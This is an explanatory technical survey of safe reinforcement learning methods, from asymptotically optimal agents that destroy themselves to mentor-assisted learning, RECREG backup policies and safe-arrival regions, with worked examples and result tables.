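Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a seemingly modest standard for learning agents puts their survival at risk. Let V be the agent's expected discounted future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the highest value any policy could have from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V tends to 0 with probability one in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over time tends to 0.

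Both versions evaluate the agent only from its current situation. A robot at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there, so no past mistake counts against it. Both versions still require the agent to keep exploring forever.

Suppose an agent has pulled a lever nine times without benefit and never pulls it again. Some other computable environment behaves identically until the tenth pull and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it never makes the tenth pull there either. Its value there stays below the best achievable value, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works after any number of pulls, so an asymptotically optimal agent must pull the lever infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance.

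The argument extends to longer plans by induction. If the agent makes a first pull infinitely often, a second pull right after it might bring the maximum reward each time, so the agent must sometimes make the second pull too. The proof also assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. It is needed because an agent that already expects nearly maximal reward forever has no reason to explore.

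Suppose the agent keeps encountering a recognisable situation in which some fixed plan of k steps would destroy it with probability above ε. The agent carries out this plan infinitely often, and it survives n separate attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. So with probability one, either the agent destroys itself or such situations stop recurring. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the proof covers only situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

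Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. But the definition also covers an agent that loses access to destruction harmlessly, by settling in an absorbing safe set where it can still do its job. The theorem excludes an agent that always has a fatal plan available and never carries it out.

The theorem also doesn't establish how quickly destruction occurs. If the attempts become increasingly rare, an agent can survive for an extremely long time even though its eventual destruction is certain.

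The result does not apply to agents held to a weaker standard than asymptotic optimality. The proof relies on hypothetical environments with a large hidden reward, and a designer who can rule these out removes the reason to keep exploring. A Bayes-optimal agent, which weighs each environment by its plausibility, can also stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but has a 50% prior chance of always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. After an unsuccessful try at step 100, however, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103, too low to justify further tries. The agent accepts a small chance of missing the better reward forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. It is not necessarily safe either, since it will risk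 being destroyed if the expected gain is large enough.

### Learning from a mentor

A mentor, such as a backup driver or a supervising surgeon, can show an agent which actions are safe before it tries them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that lets a mentor do its exploring. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability of handing over tends to zero. In the long run, its value is at least the mentor's.

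On a grid with permanent traps, Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7% of steps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Only its exploration is safe, so it can still walk into a trap on its own if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness. Its agent collects the most plausible models of the world until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better, or when the worst case has a value of zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it will never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even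 during training. The designers don't have to define the event, but its complexity must not exceed a limit they choose. The guarantee no longer applies once the mentor has caused the event, and it requires the true model to be among those the agent considers. The calculations are also intractable in general.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the Bayesian calculation with a measure of similarity. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray image, and either acts or asks the mentor. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes this chance. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

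μ₁ × μ₂ × ⋯ × μ_T,

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for the regret to tend to zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

In learning theory, an algorithm is usually required only to have an average loss per round that goes to zero. Like a limit on average cost, this requirement is too weak for safety over an infinite horizon, because the total risk can still be large.

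An assumption called local generalisation lets the agent transfer what it learns. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for one input on another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Even so, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a mentor is not enough in general. For any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

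The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't infer from the mentor's choice in one section which action is safe in another. With f sections and L = 1, the risk of the wrong action rises from zero at a section's edges to 1/(2f) at its centre. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of these. Each wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

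The problem becomes solvable if the agent also knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The rule "brake if the distance is below some threshold" gives a class of dimension 1, since no threshold makes a car brake at 20 metres but not at 10. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated on a few values. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

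The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate policy and picks a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. At random times it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has already recommended the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and asks the mentor if not. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the added risk of each mistake to L times the permitted distance between inputs.

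### How the questions and the risk fall

If n numbers describe each input, the bound on the total added risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table omits constants and logarithms, so it shows only how fast the bounds fall.

| Numbers per input | Share of questions, T = 10⁶ | Added risk, T = 10⁶ | Share of questions, T = 10¹² | Added risk, T = 10¹² |
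|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 6% | 0.004 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 52% | 0.27 |

If each input consists of ten numbers, the share of questions reaches 10% only after 10⁴² rounds, so the guarantee is practical only if a few numbers describe everything that matters about a situation.

The added risk vanishes as the planned number of rounds grows, not as time passes within a run. An agent set up for a longer mission permits smaller distances from the first round onwards. For missions of unknown length, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest the standard method of restarting the algorithm in phases, each twice as long as the one before. The added risks of these phases have a finite sum even if the mission never ends. However, the short early phases keep that sum from tending to zero, so a designer who wants a small total has to start with a long phase.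 At the rates in the table, for inputs described by one number, the bound on the total added risk is about five times the bound for the first phase.

This guarantee covers the learning period, since the product includes every risk the agent takes. It does not require a model of the environment or the value of L. But it is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a constant one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per round, even a perfect copy eventually causes one.

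The 2025 paper extends the method to decision processes with rewards and permanent mistakes. The agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks a question tends to zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind needed a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about each one. The algorithm needs no change because the agent never observes its risks, so one run meets the bound for every risk function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose risk functions that describe the chances of moving to particular states. Roughly speaking, an agent that matches the mentor on all of them reaches similar states and earns a similar reward.

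### A backup policy that takes over

Without a mentor, the learner needs another source of safety at the start. The p-safe learner had a known cautious action in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) instead starts from a known set of safe states and expands it, using a Mars rover as an example. If the slope of the ground changes by at most 2 degrees per metre and the rover can handle 25 degrees, then a reading of 15 degrees means that all ground within 5 metres is safe. The rover also needs a safe way back from each new spot, because a safe patch may be surrounded by cliffs. The rover stays safe with high probability while learning, but it never reaches good ground beyond an unsafe strip.

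*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once: a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the chance of ever failing. When the task policy proposes an action at step t, the program calculates the chance of ever failing if the system takes that action and then follows the backup policy forever. If that chance is below an allowance εₜ, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The allowances add up to at most ε, for example by shrinking in proportion to 1/(t + 1)².

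Let R be the chance of ever failing if the backup policy took control now and kept it. While the backup policy acts, the expected value of R stays the same. After a task action at step t, the expected value of R is below εₜ. So R rises by at most εₜ on average at step t, and the chance of ever failing is at most the initial R plus the sum of all the εₜ.

The paper's Theorem 1 claims a stronger result, that the chance of ever failing is at most ε if the initial R is below ε and the allowances add up to at most ε. But this doesn't count the risk that the system starts with. Suppose ε is 10%, and every action in a robot's first state has a 9% chance of failure and otherwise leads to a workshop, where the robot can wait safely or take an action with a 1.5% risk. The allowance is 6.1% at the first step, so the backup policy acts. It is 1.52% at the second, so the task policy may take the risky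 action. The total chance of failure is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.015, or about 10.4%. Under the theorem's conditions, the chance of failure is never more than 2ε, and a designer can keep it to ε by making the initial R plus the allowances at most ε.

### When a finite look-ahead is enough

Goodall and Belardinelli assume that looking a finite number of steps H* ahead, rather than infinitely far, is enough to identify actions that risk eventual failure. They assume that if an action's chance of ever leading to failure is at least εₜ, its chance of doing so within H* steps is also at least εₜ. A car that can no longer stop in time fits this assumption well because the collision follows within seconds.

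Detecting a slow danger may require looking very far ahead. In the running example with Gaussian noise and the policy u = −x, the system is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of failing within 100 steps is only 0.6%. A program that allows a 1% chance of failure would let the system continue if it looked 100 steps ahead, and would need to look 159 steps ahead to detect the danger. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing H* until the system reaches the desired level of safety. However, the system can reach that level in short test runs even if H* is too small.

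When the guarantee begins depends on what the program knows. In the exact mode, it knows all the transition probabilities, and the guarantee covers training from the first step. In the model-based mode, it estimates them from experience, and the guarantee begins only after it has tried every action in every state about

(H*/ε′)² × |S| × ln(|A||S|/δ)

times, up to a constant. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is the tolerated error and δ is the chance that the estimates mislead the program. With 100 states, 4 actions, H* = 10 and both ε′ and δ equal to 0.01, this is about a billion tries each, fatal actions included. The model-free mode learns the risks directly and has a guarantee only once learning has converged. Only the exact mode therefore protects a learner that cannot survive a failure.

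Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that also uses known transition probabilities and divides the permitted risk among the possible next states.

| Task | Required safety | Safety, RECREG | Safety, ProbShield | Return, RECREG | Return, ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
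| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. Each method fell short of the required safety on one task, but the shortfall was within the reported margin of error. The two learning modes also reached the required safety in almost all of the small test environments, and most shortfalls occurred in the larger ones.

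The method can also enforce rules about sequences of events. In the Atari game Seaquest, one rule requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. An automaton with 31 states keeps track of the rule, and breaking it counts as reaching an unsafe state. With a learned neural model of the game, RECREG scored higher than the other methods and had a low violation rate. The guarantee holds for such a model only if its predictions are accurate enough.

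### Keeping a way back to safety

A finite look-ahead can guarantee safety over an infinite horizon, without any assumption about slow dangers, if it ends in a region where the system can stay safe forever. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses this idea for systems with known dynamics and no noise. The designer first certifies that a simple linear controller keeps the system inside a small base set around an equilibrium. The safe-arrival region contains every state from which a backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without leaving the safe set.

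For a car that drives towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the base set could be all states in which the car is standing still short of the wall. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. With T = 4 seconds, the car is in the safe-arrival region if the wall is more than 40 metres away. With T = 3 seconds, the car is outside the region at that speed, however far away the wall is, because it cannot stop in time.

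In the first of two training phases, a neural network learns a backup policy. The reward is βᴺ, with β below 1, for reaching the base set safely after N steps, and zero otherwise, so faster safe arrival earns more. The network doesn't have to be verified, because the program simulates where the policy leads from the current state. A bad backup policy makes the safe-arrival region smaller but doesn't make it unsafe.

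In the second phase, a task policy learns to earn reward. A final layer replaces each action the policy proposes with the nearest one that keeps a safe return possible. To find that action, the layer calculates how the current action would change the simulated return path and limits how fast the safety margins along that path may shrink.

If the system starts in the safe-arrival region, it stays safe at every later step under any task policy, trained or untrained. The second phase can therefore be safe throughout. Runs in the first phase can enter the unsafe set, so that phase should be done in a simulator.

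Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a vehicle and a quadrotor with ten state variables. They trained every method with ten random seeds. The vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a curve that swung 2.5 metres to each side. The quadrotor had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that rose half a metre above it.

| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error |
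|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Fixed high penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adjustable penalty (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30% | 0.52 m | 59% | 1.94 m |

The learned backup policy restricted the task policy less than the hand-designed one did. Near the ceiling, it could bring the quadrotor back safely from 69% of tested states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed policy. When Yun and colleagues removed the final layer after training, no quadrotor run was safe. Adding the layer only after training restored 100% safety, but tracking errors were 41% to 45% larger than when the layer was also used during training. On one graphics processor, the first phase of quadrotor training took 40 minutes and the second almost 13 hours. The finished controller took 0.62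 milliseconds per decision.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model, since a gust missing from the simulation can push the system off its return path. For the guarantee to hold with noise, the return would have to succeed under every possible disturbance and the base set would have to be robust invariant, which is impossible for any bounded set under constant Gaussian noise.
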